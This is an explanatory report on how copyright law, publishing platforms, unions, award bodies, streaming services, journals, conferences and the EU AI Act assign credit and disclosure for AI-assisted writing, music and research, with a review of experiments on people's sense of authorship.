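Suppose someone has a model write ten drafts of a novel, keeps the best one, rewrites 30 per cent of its sentences and publishes the book under their own name. In the United States, they can own the copyright in the sentences they rewrote if the changes are more than trivial. Separately from copyright law, booksellers, author groups, unions, award bodies and music services set their own rules on whether the book may carry a logo labelling it human-written, whether the shop selling it counts it as AI-generated, and whether a script or song made in the same way could win a prize. The rules in force in late 2026 conflict.

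### Amazon's first-draft rule

In 2023, Amazon introduced AI rules for Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing platform, amid what Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* described as mounting concern about AI-generated e-books. People must tell Amazon about any AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a new book or republish one with changes.

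Amazon's *Content Guidelines* classify a text by who created it. Text created by an AI tool is AI-generated, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If a person wrote the text and then used AI to edit or check it, or took ideas from AI but wrote the text alone, it is only AI-assisted. Nobody has to declare AI-assisted text.

The person who signed the edited novel therefore has to declare it, even if they rewrote 90 per cent of the sentences or chose the best of ten drafts. A novelist who wrote every sentence and then had a model polish them all would have nothing to declare, although the finished book might contain more of the model's wording than the edited novel does.

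A practical argument for Amazon's rule is that people generally know whether they or a tool wrote the first draft, while few could say what percentage of the final wording is theirs. A first draft also sets much of the plot and the order of scenes, which usually stay the same when someone rewrites individual sentences. But the rule is unclear when a person eventually replaces every sentence of an AI draft. Amazon might still call the book AI-generated, or it might treat the draft as a source of ideas. Amazon also doesn't define how much a model can "improve" a human draft before the text counts as the model's creation.

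Amazon uses software and human reviewers to check books, and can ask for more information before a book goes on sale. It can reject or remove a book that breaks the rules, and the publisher can appeal against a removal. Amazon sells AI-generated books, so the risk is in failing to declare one. The declaration goes only to Amazon. Its AI rule doesn't require anyone to tell readers or credit the model beside the author's name, whereas a translated book has to credit its translator.

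### The Human Authored logo

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" logo for authors who want to show that they wrote their own books. Under the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, people must have written the whole text, apart from a de minimis (trifling) amount. Authors may use spelling and grammar tools that change single words, but having AI rewrite full sentences disqualifies a book. The edited novel contains far more AI text than the Guild allows. The novel that a model polished would also be disqualified, although Amazon did not require its author to disclose the use of AI.

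The Guild took its limit from the Copyright Office. If a book contains enough AI text to need a disclaimer in a copyright application, it cannot carry the logo. The edited novel's author could therefore register a copyright but not use the logo, and the disclaimer would contradict any claim to the Guild that the book qualified.

The Authors Guild's Human Authored certification at first allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining". Some authors objected, and the Guild agreed that these words could cover detailed outlines that replace human creativity. *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild therefore deleted "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. The Guild now accepts outlining with AI only "at a very high level", and considers using AI to develop characters or plot to be against the spirit of the programme. But the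 definition still covers only the text, so someone who wrote every sentence from an AI's detailed plot could perhaps sign the agreement truthfully while ignoring the Guild's advice. American copyright would probably cover all of that author's sentences.

To use the Guild's logo, each author signs an agreement promising that the book qualifies. The Guild doesn't vet books before issuing the logo because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Non-members also have to prove their identity and pay $10 per title, and the Guild limits how many new titles a person can register in a year. An author who signs falsely breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may have defrauded readers.

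The Guild replies to sceptics that publishers rely on similar promises in every book contract. They do, but such a promise deters lying only if someone might prove it false. For the edited novel, the best evidence of a false promise would probably be the chat history, which only the author can open.

### Screenwriters and studios

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, won AI terms in its 2023 contract with the studios. *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), from the union's eastern branch (WGAE), reports that 90.38 per cent of voting members approved a successor in April 2026. The new contract runs until 1 May 2030. According to a WGA summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the union when they license scripts for training commercial AI systems.

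Under these terms, set out in the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system is not a writer and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce. Suppose a studio generates ten scripts with AI, picks one and hires a writer, who rewrites 30 per cent of the sentences. The writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay, and the studio cannot pay only a rewriting fee. The studio also cannot treat the AI draft as source material for the credits, or use it to deny the writer "separated rights", such as the right to publish the story as a book.

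The writer gets this status although the model wrote most of the sentences. In effect, the contract credits the writer because there is no other human candidate. That argument is weak in copyright but works better in a labour contract. The rule is meant to stop studios from using AI drafts to cut writers' pay and credit. It does not restrict the public, because it gives the writer no new power to stop others from copying the model's sentences.

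A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer, and the WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* adds that this includes notes on a script. The contract, quoted in *WGA Agreement Regarding AI* (2023), lets a studio reject AI use that "could adversely affect the copyrightability or exploitation of the work". Studios have good reason to want this power, since they could not stop a rival from copying the sentences a model wrote.

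A screenwriter who secretly generates ten scripts with AI and rewrites 30 per cent of one breaks the contract. A colleague who does the same amount of rewriting on an AI-generated draft from the studio becomes the first writer. The outcomes differ because of disclosure and consent. Arbitrators hear claims under the agreement.

Screenwriters are protected from having AI-generated text treated as source material only if nobody has previously published or exploited that text. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* is therefore too broad in stating that AI-generated work is never source material. If the edited novel were already on sale and a studio bought the film rights, the protection would not apply, and a screenwriter adapting it might have to share the credits with the book.

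### The Oscars and the Grammys

The academy that awards the Oscars changed its rules after arguments during the 2025 awards season. Binns and Thomas (2026) trace the changes to two films that won Oscars despite the arguments: *The Brutalist*, whose makers had modified voices with AI, and *Emilia Pérez*, whose makers had used AI voice cloning.

For films released in 2026, screenplays "must be human-authored" to compete in the writing categories, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). In the acting categories, humans must demonstrably have performed the roles, with their consent. The academy can ask film-makers for more information about how they used AI and what people authored. Voice adjustments like those in *The Brutalist* would probably be acceptable, because an actor performed the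 role.

Using AI elsewhere in a film does not disqualify it. Under the rules quoted in Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced* (2026), AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Each branch of the academy considers how central a human was to the creative authorship. A film with an AI-written script could presumably still compete for its cinematography.

The academy's announcement does not define "human-authored", so it is unclear how much AI text an eligible script can contain. The natural reading of the term excludes a script in which a model wrote 70 per cent of the sentences. On that reading, a writer could count as a screenplay's first writer under the union's contract but be ineligible for an Oscar for it.

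The Grammys require much less human authorship than the Authors Guild does. Under the Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), a recording can include AI material if the human authorship is "meaningful and more than de minimis", so a half-generated song could be eligible. The Authors Guild uses "de minimis" to limit the AI's share instead, which means a half-generated book could not carry its logo.

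The human contribution also has to match the award category. If a person writes a song and a generator sings and plays it, the song could qualify for a songwriting award but not for a performance award. The reverse is true if a generator writes the song and a person sings it. Judging each contribution separately is more precise than judging the whole track at once, and it resembles the way copyright separates a person's additions from a machine's.

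The rulebook also bars "the author(s) of any A.I. material" from winning for that part of the work. This wording allows that generated material may have an author, which the Copyright Office generally denies when a person has only written prompts. MyJoyOnline reported that when the rule was new, the Recording Academy's chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., ruled out an award for "someone who just prompted AI". The rule doesn't mention choosing among outputs. Someone who generated fifty songs and entered the best would have to persuade the Academy that the choice was a meaningful contribution to songwriting or performance, and Mason's remark suggests they would fail.

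The Recording Academy decides at its own discretion and can demand any information it needs to verify an entry. It can disqualify the entry, or revoke a nomination or award if it discovers a breach later.

### Labels and bans on music services

Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to search recordings for the usually inaudible traces that music generators leave, rather than relying on people to admit that they used AI. It has tagged fully AI-generated music since June 2025 and keeps it out of its recommendations. It also removes AI tracks that people use for streaming fraud or that nobody has played for six months. McKerrell (2026), in *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music*, reports that listeners can now remove AI-generated music from their catalogue.

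Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of new uploads at the peak in June 2026. The company estimates that it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If the numbers of AI and human tracks were roughly equal, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than ten human ones.

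Those figures cover only how the sound was made. A song that someone picked from 50 outputs has the same kind of traces as the other 49, so the choice cannot affect the tag. A recording of a person singing lyrics written by a chatbot would get no tag, because the traces come from generated audio. If someone wrote all the lyrics and had a generator perform the song, it might well be tagged, even though that person owns the copyright in the lyrics.

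Spotify mostly relies on disclosure. Since April 2026, artists have been able to list AI vocals, lyrics or production in a song's credits, if their label or distributor supports this. Spotify warns that a song without such a credit may still have been made with AI. The credits are closer to ordinary attribution than most of these rules, because they tell listeners which parts of a song came from AI. But they are voluntary, and Spotify states no penalty for leaving them out.

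In September 2026 Spotify also began putting an "AI Persona" badge on the profiles of artists who appear not to exist. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026) mentions the Velvet Sundown, a fake band with AI-generated photographs whose songs became popular in 2025. Spotify asks the people behind such profiles to identify themselves, and its staff also review profiles and apply the badge, subject to appeal. By default, Spotify does not recommend music by AI personas. The badge depends on whether the artist is real, not on how the music was made. A real person who releases only generated songs does not get one, but an invented singer might, even if people wrote and played everything.

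Apple Music has its own AI labels, called Transparency Tags. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* describes them as optional and self-reported, though Apple plans to require them. In July 2026, a coalition led by the record industry bodies RIAA and IFPI proposed two standard labels for all services, one for fully AI-generated music and one for AI-assisted music, according to Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026). Any such scheme needs a rule for how much editing changes a song from fully AI-generated to AI-assisted.

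Other services ban some AI music. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) reports that Qobuz prohibits music made completely by AI. Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) describes a broader ban at Bandcamp, which covers music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and relies partly on users to report it. Editing a few bars of a generated song might make it acceptable under Qobuz's rule, but probably not under Bandcamp's.

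In 2026, Tidal first decided to tag wholly AI-generated tracks and pay no royalties on them, as Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music* reported. On 24 November, it announced that it would reject and remove such tracks from 9 December, while still accepting AI-assisted ones. Giella's *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (2026) reports that Tidal had classed 43 per cent of the tracks delivered in the previous 90 days as wholly AI-generated. The ban makes the boundary between "wholly generated" and "assisted" far more important for musicians, because it now determines whether a track stays on the service.

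### An AI hit in Australia

In May 2026 a track made with AI reached number two on a chart of the top 20 Australian singles. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) then barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts and annual awards, according to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. AI-assisted music remains eligible if, among other conditions, people wrote the song, sang the lead vocal and played the main instruments.

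ARIA had to decide whether popularity is enough to earn a place on a chart, which otherwise measures what people buy and stream. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said the changes were meant to "promote the human nature of artistry". That aim is reasonable for an award but odd for a chart, because listeners had played the track regardless of how it was made.

ARIA's test also excludes some tracks that its ban on "wholly" generated tracks would not. If a songwriter writes the words and melody but has a generator perform them, the song is not wholly generated, but it still fails the test. The same song could be eligible for a songwriting Grammy.

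### One edited text under every rule

The edited novel might have 6,000 sentences, of which the person rewrote 1,800. Film and music rules don't apply to novels, so the table below also includes a hypothetical screenplay and song lyrics made in the same way as the novel. A model wrote ten drafts of each, and a person chose one draft and rewrote 30 per cent of it. People composed the music and performed the song.

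| Rule | What matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | The person's own expression | The person owns the rewritten sentences if the changes are more than trivial, and has to disclaim the rest. |
| Amazon | Who wrote the first version | The novel is AI-generated. The person can sell it but has to declare it to Amazon. |
| Authors Guild | How much AI text remains | The novel cannot carry the logo. |
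| WGA, when the writer uses AI | The studio's consent | The writer may work this way only if the studio agrees. |
| WGA, when the studio supplies an unpublished AI draft | Whether a human or an AI wrote the draft | The person who rewrites it is the first writer. |
| Oscars | Whether the screenplay is human-authored | The screenplay is probably ineligible for a writing award. |
| Grammys | Meaningful human work in the category | The song is eligible for performance awards, and probably for songwriting ones. |
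| ARIA | Whether humans wrote and performed the song | Uncertain, because a model wrote most of the lyrics. |
| Deezer | Traces of AI in the sound | The song probably gets no tag. |
| Spotify and Apple Music | What the artist or label discloses | The artist can disclose the AI lyrics on Spotify. Apple's tags also depend on self-reporting. |
| Tidal and Qobuz | Whether AI made the whole track | The song can probably stay. |
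| Bandcamp | Whether AI made a substantial part of the music or audio | The song can probably stay, unless Bandcamp counts lyrics as part of the music. |

The person can therefore hold a copyright in 1,800 sentences of a book that Amazon counts as AI-generated. This is possible because copyright covers particular sentences, while Amazon classifies the book by how its text was first produced. If a novelist instead wrote all 6,000 sentences and a model then rewrote 4,200 of them, Amazon would probably call the book AI-assisted and not ask for a declaration. But the novelist would still have to disclaim the model's changes when registering the copyright, unless they were trivial.

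Further rewriting would help the person under some rules but not others. Each sentence they replace adds to what they can own, and enough rewriting would make the screenplay sufficiently human-authored for the Oscars, though the threshold is unknown. The Authors Guild would accept the novel only once almost all the generated text had been replaced. Amazon's classification might never change. The studio's writer would already count as the first writer, so more rewriting would not improve their status.

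Choosing the best of ten AI-generated drafts does not clearly improve the person's result under any of the rules in the table. The film academy considers how far a human was at the heart of a work, and the Recording Academy uses the word "meaningful". Both standards leave some room for selection to count, but neither body has said how much. None of the book rules requires the person to disclose the other nine drafts or share credit on the cover.

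## Credit rules in research and news

Readers act on the claims in a research paper or a news report, so journals and newsrooms mostly base credit on whether a person can take responsibility for the text. They care less than Amazon does about who produced the first draft.

### Four conditions for authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authorship brings credit but also accountability for what the journal publishes. According to *ICMJE Authorship Criteria*, one journal's summary of the rules, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

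- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- draft the work, or revise it critically for important intellectual content;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Journals thank people who meet only some of these conditions in the acknowledgements.

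A person can meet the first condition by contributing ideas, which copyright does not protect. A doctor who conceives and designs a trial has met one of the requirements for authorship before writing anything. A hired writer who writes up the results does not qualify as an author of the paper, even if they wrote every sentence that copyright could protect.

An AI model could arguably meet the first two conditions, since it can analyse data and draft text. It fails the fourth because it cannot be accountable for anything. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. For these reasons, even a model that did all the work would not be an author, and the people named on the paper would have to answer for its mistakes. Oklahoma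 State University Library quotes COPE's 2023 statement that authors are fully responsible for a manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool".

The ICMJE does not accept chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also tells people to review and edit a chatbot's output, since it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. Authors have to disclose that they used such a tool and how. BCMJ's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology* closely follows the ICMJE's wording on chatbots.

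### Someone who only selected and checked

Suppose a cardiologist designs a trial, collects the data and has a model write ten versions of the paper. The cardiologist picks the clearest version, checks every number against the data and finds nothing to change. The cardiologist easily meets the first, third and fourth conditions. The second is doubtful, because the cardiologist did not draft the paper and "revising" normally means changing something. Under a strict interpretation, the person who knows most about the trial could not be an author until they rewrote a paragraph or two. Most editors would probably accept a critical reading that could have led to changes.

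A second person, who has no trial, asks a model to find a question, analyse a public data set and write ten papers, then chooses one and checks its arithmetic. They can approve the paper and promise to answer for it, but they contributed little to its conception or analysis, so they probably fail the first condition. The model cannot be an author either, so the paper would have none. The Copyright Office reached the same result for Jason Allen's Midjourney picture, but a picture can be exhibited without an author, whereas a journal needs someone to take responsibility for a paper. This person will probably put their name on the paper anyway, because journals mostly rely on authors to report their own contributions.

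Some rules that restricted AI-generated text have been replaced by rules about responsibility. FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited AI-generated text in its 2026 papers and allowed only disclosed help with formatting, grammar and fluency. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and remain fully responsible for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026).

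### Proofs that their authors may not understand

A person's promise to be accountable for a work means little if they couldn't find an error in it. This was rarely a concern in mathematics, because writing a proof was good evidence of understanding it. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an advisory group of mathematicians describes the old norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI can now produce an argument for someone who can't do any of these things.

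Theoretical computer scientists have tried to enforce the norm at STOC, one of their main annual conferences. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worried about the number and quality of submissions, and about speakers who could not answer basic questions on their own papers. Its new rules, which it calls experiments, include:

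- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, partly because they "should be willing to stand behind their work", and the organisers post all submissions publicly.
- Each submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how they used it.

STOC also requires every listed author to be human. Each paper needs a video, which should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author, who can use AI to prepare the slides but has to give the talk personally. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits. The rule on poor talks goes further than the committee's own explanation that the paper is still the main thing under evaluation.

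Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit of five. The two previous years had about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665.

The video tests understanding better than a signature does, but it doesn't measure what the author contributed. Someone who typed one prompt and then spent a month studying the resulting proof could give an excellent talk. Someone who found a proof themselves might give a bad talk and be rejected. A recording also can't test for the committee's main concern, because nobody can interrupt it with a question and a confident speaker could read out a script that a model wrote.

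### Hiring

Universities have a similar problem when hiring. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did most of the work. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks how to judge an author's role in a paper made with AI, and whether departments would just be rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He expects disclosures of AI use to become less reliable once they affect careers, because people will word them carefully or even misleadingly. Recommendation letters might have helped, but he says many now seem to be AI-generated too.

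Fortnow passes on two proposals from a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider any number of a candidate's earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate would choose. They would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard, where people can ask questions, unlike with the STOC video.

Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funders already judge people on a few papers, often three, and ignore the rest. This removes most of the reward for generating papers in bulk. It doesn't settle what one very good paper is worth if the candidate did not devise the proof, and Huiberts notes that this worries many junior researchers. A candidate who understands the proof perfectly has shown that they can learn mathematics, but a department may also want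 evidence that they can discover new mathematics.

Another possibility is to give people more credit for the work they still do around a generated result. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss AI and research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing quickly and that academic incentives must change with them. It recommends publication formats that accommodate exposition and databases, and credit for taking part in large collaborations. A person who selects a generated proof, checks it and explains it well would get credit for the checking and explaining they did.

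### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model". It lists OpenAI as its only author and names no mathematician. The announcement is candid about where the proofs came from. Journals would instead have named a person as the author and mentioned the model in a disclosure.

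People did relatively little to direct the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372. Somebody therefore chose the problems, and somebody or something separated the successes from the failures. Under the medical journals' conditions, choosing a good question might count towards conceiving a paper. Handing over 4,000 questions looks more like running a test, and OpenAI did not claim individual credit for it.

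OpenAI did accept responsibility for the manuscripts, withdrawing three of them a day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A company can evidently correct the record without naming a human author, but it needs people to explain the proofs. To submit all 722 manuscripts to STOC with one author each, OpenAI would have needed at least 145 people, each able to give a talk on up to five papers. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, so much of the understanding will come later, from people who had no part in producing the proofs.

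### News and the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI system to produce the text must disclose that it is artificial. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they can omit the label only if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

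Suppose a model writes three reports of a council meeting for a local newspaper. An editor picks one, checks the vote counts against the minutes and publishes it unchanged. The newspaper does not have to label the report as AI-generated, even though the editor has no copyright in any of its sentences under the American approach and would struggle to show any free and creative choices under the European one. If the newspaper's website posts the same report automatically, the report needs a label. It presumably also needs one if the editor checks the site every evening and deletes bad reports, because readers will have seen the reports before anyone reviewed them.

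The exception applies only to text, where an editor's judgment can replace the label. A realistic fake photograph or recording, which the Act calls a deep fake, needs a disclosure even after an editor has approved it. This requirement is based on the assumption that a viewer could still be deceived. Text is not obviously safer, because a generated article can contain an invented quotation, but an editor can check a quotation by calling the person who supposedly said it.

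The Act does not define how careful the review must be, so skimming a headline before publishing arguably counts. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in December 2025, would have required publishers who rely on the exception to record who was responsible, how they organised the review and when they approved the final version. Such a record makes it harder to invent a review afterwards, but somebody would still have to ask the editor to find out whether they checked every fact or spent ten seconds on the text.

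The Associated Press, one of the largest news agencies, set a stricter rule for its staff in August 2023. It told journalists not to use generative AI to create publishable content, and to treat anything such a tool produced as "unvetted source material". Under that guidance, a journalist who checked a generated report would still have had to write the story. The agency had been less strict about an older kind of automation. From 2014 it published company earnings reports that software had written from financial data. These reports had no reporter's byline and ended with a line naming the software's maker, so readers could see that no journalist had written them.

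### Credit for someone who wrote nothing

A rule based on responsibility can give credit for careful selection, which most other rules ignore. Someone who checks ten drafts against the evidence and publishes the only accurate one has done something valuable, even if they change nothing. If they had picked a draft at random, they might have published the same text, but they would be unable to answer questions about it, as a good editor or a hostile audience at a research talk would soon discover.

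The rule also gives readers somebody to complain to. Someone wrongly accused of fraud in a generated article needs a publisher that can correct the article and pay damages, and a label saying "made with AI" does little to help.

Readers usually assume that the person named at the top of a text wrote it, and in medicine this assumption has misled them. Documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to draft articles about hormone therapy, which academics then signed. The academics had approved the articles and accepted responsibility for them, but readers did not know that a company with drugs to sell had shaped the text. The ICMJE's second condition, on drafting or revising, exists partly to discourage such arrangements. Leaving out a model is less harmful because it has no comparable product to sell, but the person who signs still gets credit for writing, and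 perhaps for thinking, that they did not do. Disclosure corrects this in journals, but Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act allows a newspaper that has reviewed a generated article to publish it under a reporter's name without telling readers that it was generated.

Some journals can already give credit more precisely through CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles that separates "validation" from "writing – original draft" and "writing – review & editing". The cardiologist who checked the model's paper could take credit for designing the trial and validating the results, and the AI disclosure could cover the original draft. Newspapers could do the same with a line such as "Generated with AI, checked by" and the editor's name, although the Act does not require it.

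## Experiments on who people think the author is

Most credit rules rely on people to report honestly what they did and what the AI did. Researchers have run experiments on how users see their own part in AI-assisted work and how observers divide the credit. Many of these experiments measure psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it.

### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

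In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 English speakers each produce four postcards from New York for *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). Participants wrote one card themselves. The language model GPT-3 supplied the text for the other three: participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three versions, and took the only version offered for a third. They then posted each card on a blog-style website with an empty author field.

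Participants mostly felt that the generated texts should belong to the AI. But for each of the three methods, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field, and most of the others signed the card themselves. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

The experiment varied what the person did. Choosing one of three cards gave people no more sense of ownership, control or leadership than taking the only card. Editing gave them a greater sense of control than choosing did, but did not reliably increase their sense of ownership. People found choosing more appealing, rating it 4.94 out of 7, against 3.99 for taking the only card. With 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on ownership, and participants chose from only three ready-made postcards, whereas Jason Allen had 2,496 images.

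A second experiment, with 96 people, tested only the case where the person takes the text as it is. This time participants picked the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 chose the AI. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the menu probably explains much of the increase. If so, a disclosure form that lists AI as an option will get more honest answers than one with a blank text box.

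Each participant also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 people credited a human ghostwriter. People felt slightly more ownership of the AI's card than of Sasha's. (The difference in naming is less secure. The paper reports a test statistic of 31.92 for it, but counts of 71 and 79 from the same 96 people could not produce a value above 8.)

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes two possible reasons why people underreport AI's part: its help makes a task feel easy, so they overrate their own ability, and they stop noticing its contribution. Neither fully explains why participants signed the postcards, because they knew that the AI had written them. Some compared the AI to a word processor, which nobody credits, and one expected friends to be offended by a card that the sender had not bothered to write.

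### Longer prompts and first drafts

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied prompt length. Their 31 participants each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves and generated the other three with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts of 3 words, 50 to 100 words, or 150 to 200 words. They could generate each story only once, so they could not choose between different outputs.

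Ownership averaged 1.80 out of 7 with the three-word prompt, 3.90 with the medium one, 4.57 with the longest, and 6.29 for the story people wrote themselves. Even when the prompt was as long as the story, people felt less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves. A second experiment used even longer prompts, but ownership levelled off. Ownership was more closely related to the prompt's similarity to the story than to the time people spent, which suggests that people cared about finding their own material in the result. However, much of that material was plot, which copyright mostly treats as an idea.

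According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), earlier research found that people felt less ownership when the AI wrote and they edited than when they wrote and the AI edited. Paragraph-length suggestions also reduced ownership more than single-sentence suggestions did.

*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant for people who offer mental health support online, supports the same conclusion. One participant felt most secure writing a reply and then having the AI strengthen it. Another, who had mostly edited the AI's text, wished the order had been reversed. *PeerPen* infers that the order of contributions matters more than their proportions, but two people's comments are weak evidence for that. Still, Amazon's first-draft rule fits these writers' feelings better than a percentage limit would.

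Findings conflict on whether adapting a model to its users strengthens their sense of ownership over the text. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half their first group and found no effect on ownership. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermines it, while some users say that a model which has learned their style helps them keep a text their own. The tasks and models differed, and a good imitation of someone's style could plausibly strengthen ownership because the text sounds like them, or weaken it because they have less left to do.

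### Approving and rejecting

Selection and filtering come up more directly in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026). In an August 2026 survey, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. They received 64 responses describing at least one task, 52 of them complete.

People disowned work that they had only approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Rejecting bad outputs sometimes made people feel more ownership, because seeing what they disliked helped them work out what they wanted, and they then made something different. The owner of the hourly poems, who only deletes, is closer to the people who only approved.

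The survey also showed that people can feel they own work they could not have done alone. When asked about a task they felt they owned, only 42 per cent were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63 per cent for a task they disowned. Two respondents had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw, and were delighted to see AI illustrate their ideas. Under the Copyright Office's approach, they would probably own their text but not the pictures.

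Wei and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and got mostly highly educated, heavy users of AI, so the percentages may not apply to other groups. The respondents also chose which tasks to describe and relied on memory, and *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember whether they created something with AI.

### The portrait of Edmond de Belamy

On 25 October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500, after estimating the price at about $10,000. Christie's told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, an art collective in Paris, had selected the image, printed it and put it up for sale. The program had learned from old paintings collected online, and Obvious seems to have used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist. Neither Barrat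 nor the researchers who invented the method received any of the money.

The sale prompted Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) to test, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, whether such language changes who gets the credit. They ran two studies on Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a story modelled on the sale and divided responsibility among an artist who trained the program, a curator who selected the final picture and took it to auction, a technologist who invented the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the program learned from. They also rated the AI's own responsibility. In some versions the picture sold well, and in others it infringed copyright and led to a fine.

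The first study found that people who saw the AI as more human-like held it more responsible, giving it an average rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the other participants. In the second study, about 320 people read a description of the AI as either the artist's tool or an artist itself. Those who read about the AI as an artist gave the human artist less credit and the technologist more, although the people in the story had the same roles in both versions. The same shift appeared when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

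In both versions, participants gave the curator, who selected the picture, less credit than the artist but more than the crowd or the technologist, who invented the method used to make it. But the curator also took the picture to auction, and participants may have been giving credit for that. The "agent" version gave the AI both more human-like language and more independent behaviour, so it is unclear which change shifted the credit.

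### Credit for particular contributions

A later study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing a text at work with a partner, who was an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for 78. They rated the partner's credit for 18 kinds of involvement on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

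| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Removed less important ideas | −1.69 | −1.38 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote all of it on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Of these contributions, removing less important ideas is the closest to selection. A colleague who did this was credited as a secondary author, but an AI received only an acknowledgement. Adding ideas earned more credit than removing them, and changes to content generally earned more credit than changes to form.

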